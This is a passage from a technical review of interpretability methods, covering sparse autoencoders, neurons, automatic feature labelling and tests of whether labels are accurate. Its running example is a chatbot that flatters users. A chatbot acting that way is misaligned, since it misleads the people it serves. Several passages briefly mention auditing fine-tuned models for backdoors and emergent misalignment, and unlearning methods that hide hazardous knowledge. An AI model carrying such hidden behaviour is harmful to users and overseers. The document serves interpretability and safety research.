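A dictionary's features also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed gives a different set. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 comparison in which two SAEs trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. In their own experiments, which counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, roughly half were shared. They also cite evidence that groups of features recur more reliably than individual ones. The features from two runs cover much the same part of the space, even when they divide it differently. A feature that appears in only one run could still be useful for detecting something, but it would be a mistake to treat it as one of the model's own parts.

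Finally, an SAE can only describe concepts as straight directions, and some concepts have other shapes. The days of the week form a ring that lies in a plane, so no single feature can represent it. A dictionary might cover the ring with one feature for each day, but the list of features wouldn't show that Sunday comes next to Monday. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the assumption that features add and scale in a simple way. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary features do. It does mean that doubling a feature may do something other than double the amount of the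 concept.

### Massive activations

In five of their ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the most important features were less likely than random ones to reappear in another training run. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one from the reconstruction. Between 44 and 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for a random 50. This is a particular problem for debugging because people often use such a ranking to decide which features to investigate.

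The cause is massive activations, a few entries in the residual stream with enormous values, often at the first token of the text. These values depend little on what the text is about, and they are so large that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction.

A top-k SAE can rebuild this dominant direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and an activation has the value 10 along it. One feature pointing in that direction can rebuild the activation exactly. So can two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with values of 6.25, because their second entries cancel. Both versions have zero error, so the random seed determines which one the SAE learns. If the investigator removes the first feature of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, −3.75). The −3.75 affects the model like a strong concept that was never there, and predictions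 get worse. Most of the damage comes from breaking the cancellation, though it makes the feature seem important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested.

An L1 penalty discourages this, because the penalty is 10 for the single feature and 12.5 for the pair. The table gives, for each rule, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run.

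| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Top-k | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

Massive activations also make reconstructions look better than they are. If a fraction *w* of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the error on the remaining variance, where the concepts are, is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported error. For GPT-2, that factor is around 33. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

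To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. The share of top-50 features that recur then rises to between 73 and 99.5%, and inserting the SAE does up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. Someone using a ready-made dictionary can get the same gain in reproducibility by excluding from the ranking the features that point partly along the dominant direction, which are about 1% of the total. Neither method makes the whole dictionary much more stable. Between 44 and 68% of all features recur, and even the improved SAEs leave a substantial part of the activation unexplained.

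### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Researchers accepted these problems because neurons seemed worse. Many neurons are polysemantic, and if the cause is superposition, looking more closely at single neurons won't help. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, points out that superposition is only one explanation for the polysemanticity researchers have observed. Even without superposition, a model could give each concept a direction exactly perpendicular to all the others, and each direction could still span several neurons.

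In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that established superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay. In another well-known example, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons and then be recovered by later neurons. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

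Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons uninterpretable, each neuron in the smaller networks should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, their neurons responded to broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. This is the essay's best evidence, though it concerns an image model.

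Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron builds on its earlier triggers to develop new ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these triggers were unrelated, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". Neurons in these models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each sign of a neuron's activation is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4%. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, would therefore count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as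 a single job and how weak an activation the audit includes. Even so, they are far above the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project he started found interpretable in 2023.

The essay drew sharp criticism. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

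InceptionV1 itself also provides some counterevidence. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on its early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons, filling gaps in the set researchers had catalogued. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into more consistent parts. Cammarata attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture, but that would not explain the features that individual neurons did not reveal in the early layers.

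Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two, expecting this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that interference would add too much noise if neurons also computed on overlapping concepts, and that the residual stream needs compression far more. In Llama 2 7B, for example, about 352,000 neurons write to a residual stream with only 4,096 entries. If Linsefors is right, one could read neurons directly but would still need probes or a dictionary to separate concepts in the residual stream.

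### How many neurons matter at once

Even if every neuron were interpretable, a fault that involved all of them would be too complicated to explain neuron by neuron. Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons a simple behaviour needs, using sentences such as "The parents", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each contributed to the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. With about 200 neurons kept, the model's preference was almost as strong as with all of them. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

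Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better method for estimating contributions. They also applied the method to a two-step question, naming the capital of a given city's state, and found small sets of neurons that mapped the city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. Both tasks are simple and have a clear right answer, so a fault such as flattery may well involve many more neurons.

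*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) examines how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs to predict text in general. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, chosen separately for each token, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

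*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew with size, by a factor of 1.4 to 6, in the three other model families that don't use mixture-of-experts.

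The reply also reports that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to only a few distinct tokens, but mainly because the router had already grouped similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model.

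With 286,000 neurons per token, a complete explanation would be too long for a person to read. This length matters less for debugging, where the investigator wants to explain one difference in behaviour and can ignore neurons that contribute equally to the good reply and the bad one.

### What neurons respond to and what they add

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes", according to which parts of the network drove the neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text rarely mentions, for example, Colorado, so a description as vague as "American places" could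 score well for a neuron that responds to the state. In a harder test, the researchers used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron.

These results apply mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range, where neurons have most of their effect. Weak activations are less specific. Cammarata's example is a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

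The text used for such tests may matter even more than the strength of the activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that interpretability is meant to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works on familiar text proves little. The post asks what text Goodfire used and suggests harder kinds, including invented patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safety training). It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For debugging, the objection about familiar text seems the most serious, because faults often come from unusual inputs, and a neuron with a clear role on ordinary web pages may do something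 else on those inputs.

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program look at what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so a neuron that fires on several unrelated inputs may still contribute the same thing each time. Cammarata describes a similar case, where the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read these vectors as words with the J-lens, which a later section explains. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of the neurons involved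 represented something related to the fact.

The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It means someone who knows the context can usually tell what a neuron is adding. A description based only on the neuron's inputs could still mislead. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel.

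Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what makes them fire and what their output adds. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained methods. A probe is therefore still the better detector when the investigator can name the concept and has examples of it, but neurons are useful without any examples.

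Neurons also offer a direct way to find out what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. The comparison helped an auditor find what training had done to models with hidden behaviours, such as backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) and emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An SAE is harder to use for this, because a dictionary trained on the original model may not fit the fine-tuned one, and the features of a newly trained dictionary don't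 line up with the old ones.

### Choosing between a dictionary and neurons

For a given bug, the choice between neurons and dictionary features should depend on which reproduces the fault with fewer parts. Arora and colleagues' method allows a fair comparison. The investigator collects prompts on which the chatbot flatters the user and similar prompts on which it doesn't, then estimates how much each neuron and each feature contributes to the difference. For neurons and features separately, they keep the top 10, 100 or 1,000 and replace the rest with their average values, to see how many are needed to bring back the flattery on prompts not used for the ranking. Then they replace only the top ones with their averages to see whether the flattery stops. The prompts must include the unusual ones that caused complaints, since results on ordinary text may not carry over to them.

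The investigator should rank the SAE's remainder, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, alongside the features. If the remainder ranks near the top, the dictionary has missed part of the cause, and labelling the features won't recover it. When a few features do reproduce the fault, the investigator should check that a second SAE trained from another seed also contains them, and that they don't lie partly along the dominant direction. If a ready-made dictionary has no second version, the investigator can still check the features against a probe.

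Neurons seem the better place to start if the fault appeared after fine-tuning or nobody has trained a dictionary for the model, because they need no extra training and omit none of the MLP layers' activations. They are less useful when the behaviour depends heavily on attention. For example, if the chatbot flatters users who mention that they wrote the plan themselves, neurons at the word "my" may detect this, and attention then copies the information to the token where the reply begins. There may be no neuron at that later token that represents authorship, although a feature or probe on the residual stream could find it there.

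A person can read through 200 neurons in a day or two. If accounting for the fault takes 20,000 neurons but only 30 features, a dictionary is worth the extra work and errors. If it takes thousands of both, neither method has isolated the concept responsible, and labels for the top few would explain only a small part of the chatbot's behaviour.

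## Writing the label

Suppose the ranking has left the investigator with 30 features that together reproduce the chatbot's flattery, each identified only by an index number. Somebody may already have described them. In November 2026 Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. If nobody has, a language model usually writes the label from examples. In either case the labeller's evidence matters, because a description of when a feature fires can leave out how it affects the reply.

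### Drafting from examples

Most automatic labelling still follows the method OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons in 2023. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record how active the feature or neuron is at each token, pick out some passages, and ask a second language model what they have in common. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) used 512-token excerpts from web pages. They put square brackets around the tokens where the activation was in the top tenth for that excerpt, then gave the excerpts to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 at a time, and asked for a concise summary.

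An excerpt for a flattery feature might read "This is a [brilliant] plan and you should be [proud] of it". Without the brackets, the labeller might conclude that the feature is about business plans.

The labeller can then revise its draft. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) scored each description by how well it predicted a neuron's activations on held-out text (the next section covers such scores). They then showed the labeller its earlier attempts with their scores and asked for a better one. Across three models and four layers in each, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, and the gains levelled off after five rounds. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The gain is useful, but rewording can't supply evidence that the labeller never saw, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter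 of the variation in a neuron's activity.

### Which examples to show

Labelling a feature from only the passages where it is most active often gives a label that is too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to praise in general, and the corpus is full of book reviews. The 20 strongest passages might all praise novels, so the labeller writes "praise for novels", and an investigator looking into business plans skips the feature. The label can also be wrong, because if the strongest passages all come from one website's template, the labeller may describe the template instead of the concept.

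Kopf and colleagues reduced this risk by taking 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of activations. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) drew 100 examples from the whole range. They sorted a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and gave each activation in a bin of *n* a weight of 1/*n*^0.9. If a bin of weak activations has 10,000 members and a bin of very strong ones has 10, their total weights are 10,000^0.1 (about 2.5) and 10^0.1 (about 1.3). The strong bin is therefore about half as likely as the weak one to supply the first example, even though it is a thousand times smaller.

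How far down the range of activations to go depends on what is being labelled. Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider the strongest examples a sensible choice for neurons, whose activations are noisier, and recommend the full range for learned features. Kopf and colleagues found that labels fitted the strongest quarter of activations best. A labeller that has to account for every faint activation tends to write a vague label. It seems better to show the weaker examples separately, with their strengths, so that the labeller can record, for example, that a feature activates most strongly on praise of the user's work and weakly on any compliment. A few similar passages on which the feature does not activate, such as hostile reviews of the same novels, help to show where the concept stops.

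### What the unit makes the model say

Even a perfect set of passages shows only when a feature or neuron fires, so evidence about its effect has to come from the model's output. For example, applying the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of to an activation gives a ranked list of the words the feature promotes. In a 2025 ACL paper, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues added this kind of output evidence to the usual labelling pipeline and called the results output-centric descriptions.

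Another way to label a unit is to remove it and see what the model predicts instead. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The labelling model receives up to 100 examples, each with the preceding text, the actual next token, and Llama's top predictions with and without the neurons. It is instructed to look at what changes between the two sets of predictions and ignore the topic of the text.

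The "John" neuron from the previous section, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel author. Shone and Dunlap point out that an existing automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. A labeller can easily make this mistake because passages about password security and passages about the New Testament have little in common except the next word, which may not have appeared yet when the neuron fires.

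The neuron's sign makes it even easier to miss. A neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is closed, the neuron adds very little. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector *w*. Suppose the dot product of *w* with the output matrix's row for "John" is −0.5, and the neuron's activation is −4. Leaving aside the later layers and the final rescaling, the neuron adds −4 × −0.5 = 2 to the score for "John", which multiplies the odds of that word by about seven. But someone who applied the logit lens to *w* and read the top of the list would find the words the neuron suppresses, while "John" would be at the bottom. A pipeline that shows the labeller only positive activations, as Kopf and colleagues' does, would also leave out the passages where this neuron's gate is open.

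For comparison, Neuronpedia lists two automatic labels for a sparse autoencoder feature from layer 11 of the same model. One is "John", and the other, from a different labeller, is a sentence about spikes on the name "John" and close variants like "Johnson" in lists of proper names. According to these labels, the feature detects a name already in the text. If the model wrongly recommended John the Ripper when asked about password tools, the question wouldn't contain "John", so this feature would probably be inactive and removing it would do nothing. The layer 28 neuron would be a much more likely cause. An index that labelled both "John" would hide this difference.

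### Reading the weights

One can write some labels from little or no text by comparing a feature's encoder weights and decoder direction with the model's vocabulary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied the encoder weights by the vectors the model looks up for input tokens to find which tokens switch a feature on. They multiplied the decoder direction by the output matrix to find which tokens the feature promotes. In layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one feature's list begins "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", and another's consists of forms of "your" in several languages.

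Most features do not give such tidy lists. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar vectors in the model, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of one layer. The tidy lists predict real effects. When the researchers removed features one at a time, the top token's score changed more for the semantic feature than for a matched non-semantic feature in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer and model, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the matched features.

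In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices for input and output tokens, the two readings are useful at different depths. Many features in the first layers have a coherent list of input tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Almost no features have a coherent list of output tokens at the start, but over half do at the last layer. Labels in this model should therefore give more weight to what a feature detects if it is early, and to what it promotes if it is late. In the middle layers, both lists may be incoherent. Liu and Deng point out that a feature there can still have a precise function that no list of words would reveal, such as making a token more or less likely to attract attention from later ones.

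Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens builds labels from connections between features as well. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes instead of rebuilding an activation. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (*d* · *e*)

where *d* is the earlier feature's decoder direction and *e* is the later feature's encoder weights. Only the activation depends on the text. If *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *e* = (1, 0.5, 0), the dot product is 1, so an activation of 3 contributes 3 to the later feature on any input. WeightLens keeps only unusually strong connections, and a later feature inherits the tokens of the earlier features that drive it. It then runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards any that fail to activate the feature. The remaining words are the label,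 and no language model has to write anything.

On Gemma 2 2B, WeightLens labels scored higher than Neuronpedia's on clarity, which measures whether text written from the label activates the feature (0.47 against 0.28 at layer 12, and 0.71 against 0.50 at layer 21). They scored lower on purity, which measures whether the feature's strong activations are confined to the described concept (0.02 against 0.08 at layer 12, and 0.65 against 0.73 at layer 21). So the words in a WeightLens label tend to activate the feature, but they're often a small part of what activates it. The method is meant only for features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context.

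Labelling features that depend on context requires the companion method, CircuitLens. For each passage, it traces which earlier tokens helped activate the feature through attention, and hides everything else from the labeller. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed it because marking only the active tokens often produced labels like "variety of words on variety of topics". Suppose the flattery feature fires on "brilliant" only when the user has written "my plan" several lines earlier. Ordinary highlighting marks "brilliant", and the label becomes "words of praise", which restates the symptom. CircuitLens would also keep "my", if attention carried it forward, and the labeller might then write "praise for something the user made", which suggests a cause of the bug.

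### When one label is not enough

Kopf and colleagues designed PRISM for units that may respond to several things. It sorts the 1,000 excerpts into five clusters by textual similarity and labels each cluster separately. Earlier researchers had described one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it some labels about quantities and time periods and others about indefinite articles. These two groups may be more closely related than they look, since a phrase like "a week" contains an indefinite article and is also a quantity.

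To compare labels, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each label and checked whether those texts activated the unit more than random text did. The table gives the AUROC.

| Units labelled | Earlier method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 (OpenAI's 2023 recipe) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 (output-centric) | 0.52 | 0.71 |
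| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 (output-centric) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 (output-centric) | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's lead comes entirely from picking the best of five labels. With only ten texts per label, the best of five labels unrelated to a neuron would score about 0.61 on average by chance. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is well above that and the 0.71 for Llama is somewhat above it, so some of the labels do describe their neurons. For SAE features, there is no sign that five labels beat one. The output-centric labels may be better than they look here, because the test doesn't measure how well a label describes what a unit promotes.

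NeuronScope uses a different method to give a neuron several labels. A language model drafts one long description that keeps every plausible cue, another splits it into single conditions, and a third groups the conditions that mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

I would not take these counts as evidence of how many jobs a neuron has.

 

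PRISM always produces five labels, and NeuronScope's first step is designed to collect as many cues as it can. When Tigges and colleagues instead grouped activations by cause and effect, most neurons had one main mode. The "John" neuron shows how both results can hold. Its activations fall into two groups by text, computer security and scripture, but they all have the same effect. CircuitLens also groups passages by cause. If three components drove the feature in each of two passages, and two of those components were the same, the passages have a similarity of 2/4, because four different components were involved. For debugging, groups based on cause or effect are usually more useful than groups based on topic, since a repair has to act on something inside the model.

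### Labellers that read the direction itself

Collecting examples for every feature in a large dictionary takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each new dictionary. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to label features without them. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it read a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, and trained the layers above that point to produce the feature's label. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, and a language model filtered out the poor ones.

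After training on 48,000 pairs, a version built on Gemma 3 27B matched the reference label for 52% of unseen features at layer 16, as judged by another language model. It matched 1.6% before training and 36% with 1,500 pairs. Smaller models did much worse, with Gemma 3 1B reaching at most 20% on the same kind of test. Agreement was also lower at later layers. At layer 53 of the 27B model, it was 27% with 24,000 pairs. The trained labeller also worked on a second dictionary for layer 16, where it matched 64% of the references. When the researchers added together the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", it labelled the sum "love of coffee".

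Agreement with a reference label is a weak standard, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because the references are themselves guesses from top-activating examples. The labeller has learned to predict those guesses and may have learned their mistakes too. Sometimes its label is better than the reference. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's label was "forever", the most active token in every example. A sensible use would be to draft labels for a whole dictionary with little compute, then collect examples and output evidence for the few dozen features that turn up in an investigation.

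### Wording

A good label separates what a unit detects from what it promotes, meaning the words it makes more likely to come next. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues added promoted words to WeightLens labels without distinguishing them from the words that activate the feature, clarity fell at all four layers they tested, for example from 0.71 to 0.63 at layer 21. Words that a feature only promotes mislead someone trying to write text that activates it. The two kinds of evidence can also suggest quite different labels, as they do for an OpenAI feature called "provocative" that a later section discusses.

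A neuron's label should also give the sign. "John" is a poor label for neuron 2760. A longer label is better: "When negative, promotes 'John'; seen for John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel." It shows which activations to look at and how few contexts support the claim. It also leaves open whether the neuron promotes "John" for others with that name, because two examples can't settle that.

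A label should be only as narrow as the evidence requires. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* distinguishes neurons that promote one token after a family of related triggers, neurons that promote the vocabulary of a whole subject, and neurons that promote one token in unrelated contexts. An investigator would choose a different repair for each of the labels "promotes 'excellent' after a user shares their work", "promotes words of praise" and "promotes 'excellent' almost everywhere". The last might describe a verbal habit that has little to do with flattery.

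The label should also include exceptions, especially those that would cause false alarms. For the chatbot, a usable entry might read: "Detects praise for something the user made, at the praising word. Also fires on book blurbs. Does not fire on praise for third parties. Promotes 'brilliant' and 'impressive'. Based on the top 1% of activations in English chat transcripts." The last sentence is easy to leave out, but readers need it to know that nobody has checked the label on other material, such as French conversations or computer code.

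## Testing whether the label is true

The chatbot's feature is now labelled as detecting praise for something the user made. If that is right, someone who knows only the label should be able to tell which new passages activate the feature. Most tests check this with a second language model as the judge, on passages the labeller has not seen. Wrong labels can score well, so an investigator needs to know how a test chose its passages and what its score measures.

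### Four ways to test a label

In a detection test, the judge reads the label and several passages and says whether each passage activates the feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed the judge five passages at a time and scored each feature on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activations to detect labels that fit only the strongest examples. For one feature, the judge was right on 74% of passages when given a label about buffers that separate or protect things, and on 93% when given a broader label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy".

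Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right word, which detection does not show. The tester marks some tokens in each passage. In some passages these are tokens on which the feature is active, as in "This is a [brilliant] plan", and in others they are tokens on which it is inactive. The judge says whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Fuzzing is a weak test of whether a label captures context. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled, roughly, as verbs that connect a subject to further details about it. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could match a marked "is" to the label but could not predict which passages would activate the feature, because almost every passage contains a verb like that.

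Simulation is the strictest of these tests. The judge predicts how active the feature will be at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations (1 is perfect and 0 means no relation). A feature for web addresses containing search terms scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge had to predict which parts of each address would be active. Paulo and colleagues estimated that testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, would cost at least $3,600 for simulation, compared with $676 for fuzzing and $588 for detection.

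The fourth test, which Kopf and colleagues used to compare labels, needs no judge. A language model writes new passages that fit the label, and the tester checks whether they activate the feature. The test doesn't show what else activates the feature. If the feature responds to all praise and the label is "praise for novels", every passage will praise a novel, so the label will pass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) concludes that tests of this kind favour labels that are too specific.

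Templates avoid some of this problem. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", with different names in each position. They knew exactly which sentences fitted a label such as "the person receiving the book is Mary", so they could count the fitting sentences that did not activate a feature and the other sentences that did. The method works only for concepts that someone can vary cleanly in a template, which is harder to do with flattery than with a name.

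All four tests concern when a feature is active. The interventions in a later section test whether the feature affects the model's reply.

### Precision, recall and rare features

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. Out of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the first three. Precision is the share of items fitting the label on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of items on which the neuron fires that fit the label. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, because the label misses the cat. "Animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2. The F1 score combines the two:

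F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.8 for "dog", 0.67 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". Makelov and colleagues use the names precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept, but F1 is the same either way.

Low precision and low recall cause different mistakes in an investigation. If a label has low precision, the feature is often inactive on text that fits the label, so an investigator who sees no activity may wrongly rule the concept out. If it has low recall, the feature is often active on text that doesn't fit the label, so an investigator may wrongly conclude that the concept, such as flattery, is present.

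Precision is hard to achieve for a rare feature. Suppose a feature fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and a judge using the label is right 95% of the time on both firing and silent passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge flags 95 of the 100 that activate the feature, but also 5% of the 99,900 silent ones, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages activate the feature, a precision of 1.9%. The judge's accuracy is 95%, while a judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

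The usual test hides this because it uses equal numbers of firing and silent passages. With 100 of each, the same judge would flag 95 firing passages and 5 silent ones, for a precision of 95%.

AUROC doesn't reveal this either, because it compares random firing passages with random silent ones, however rare the firing ones are. When the judge answers only yes or no, and ties count as half, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on firing passages and its accuracy on silent ones. Here, AUROC and balanced accuracy are both 0.95. The table shows how little balanced accuracy changes when a label for the same feature is too broad, assuming the judge applies the label perfectly.

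| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad: fits twice as many passages | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.9995 |
| Too narrow: fits half as many passages | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on 18 metrics, using vision and language models. They took each neuron's correct concept and either deleted half of its positive labels at random or added an equal number of false ones. A sound metric should fall in both cases. Adding false labels lowered F1 for 99.8% of neurons, but it lowered AUROC for only 59% and balanced accuracy for only 54%. Five metrics passed both checks: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the overlap between two sets as a share of everything in either), and area under the precision-recall curve.

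Correlation passed only when the test passages were a representative sample. To save money, simulation tests often take half their passages from those that activate the neuron most. With that sampling, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons. Oversampling those passages brings the score closer to measuring recall alone.

### Near misses

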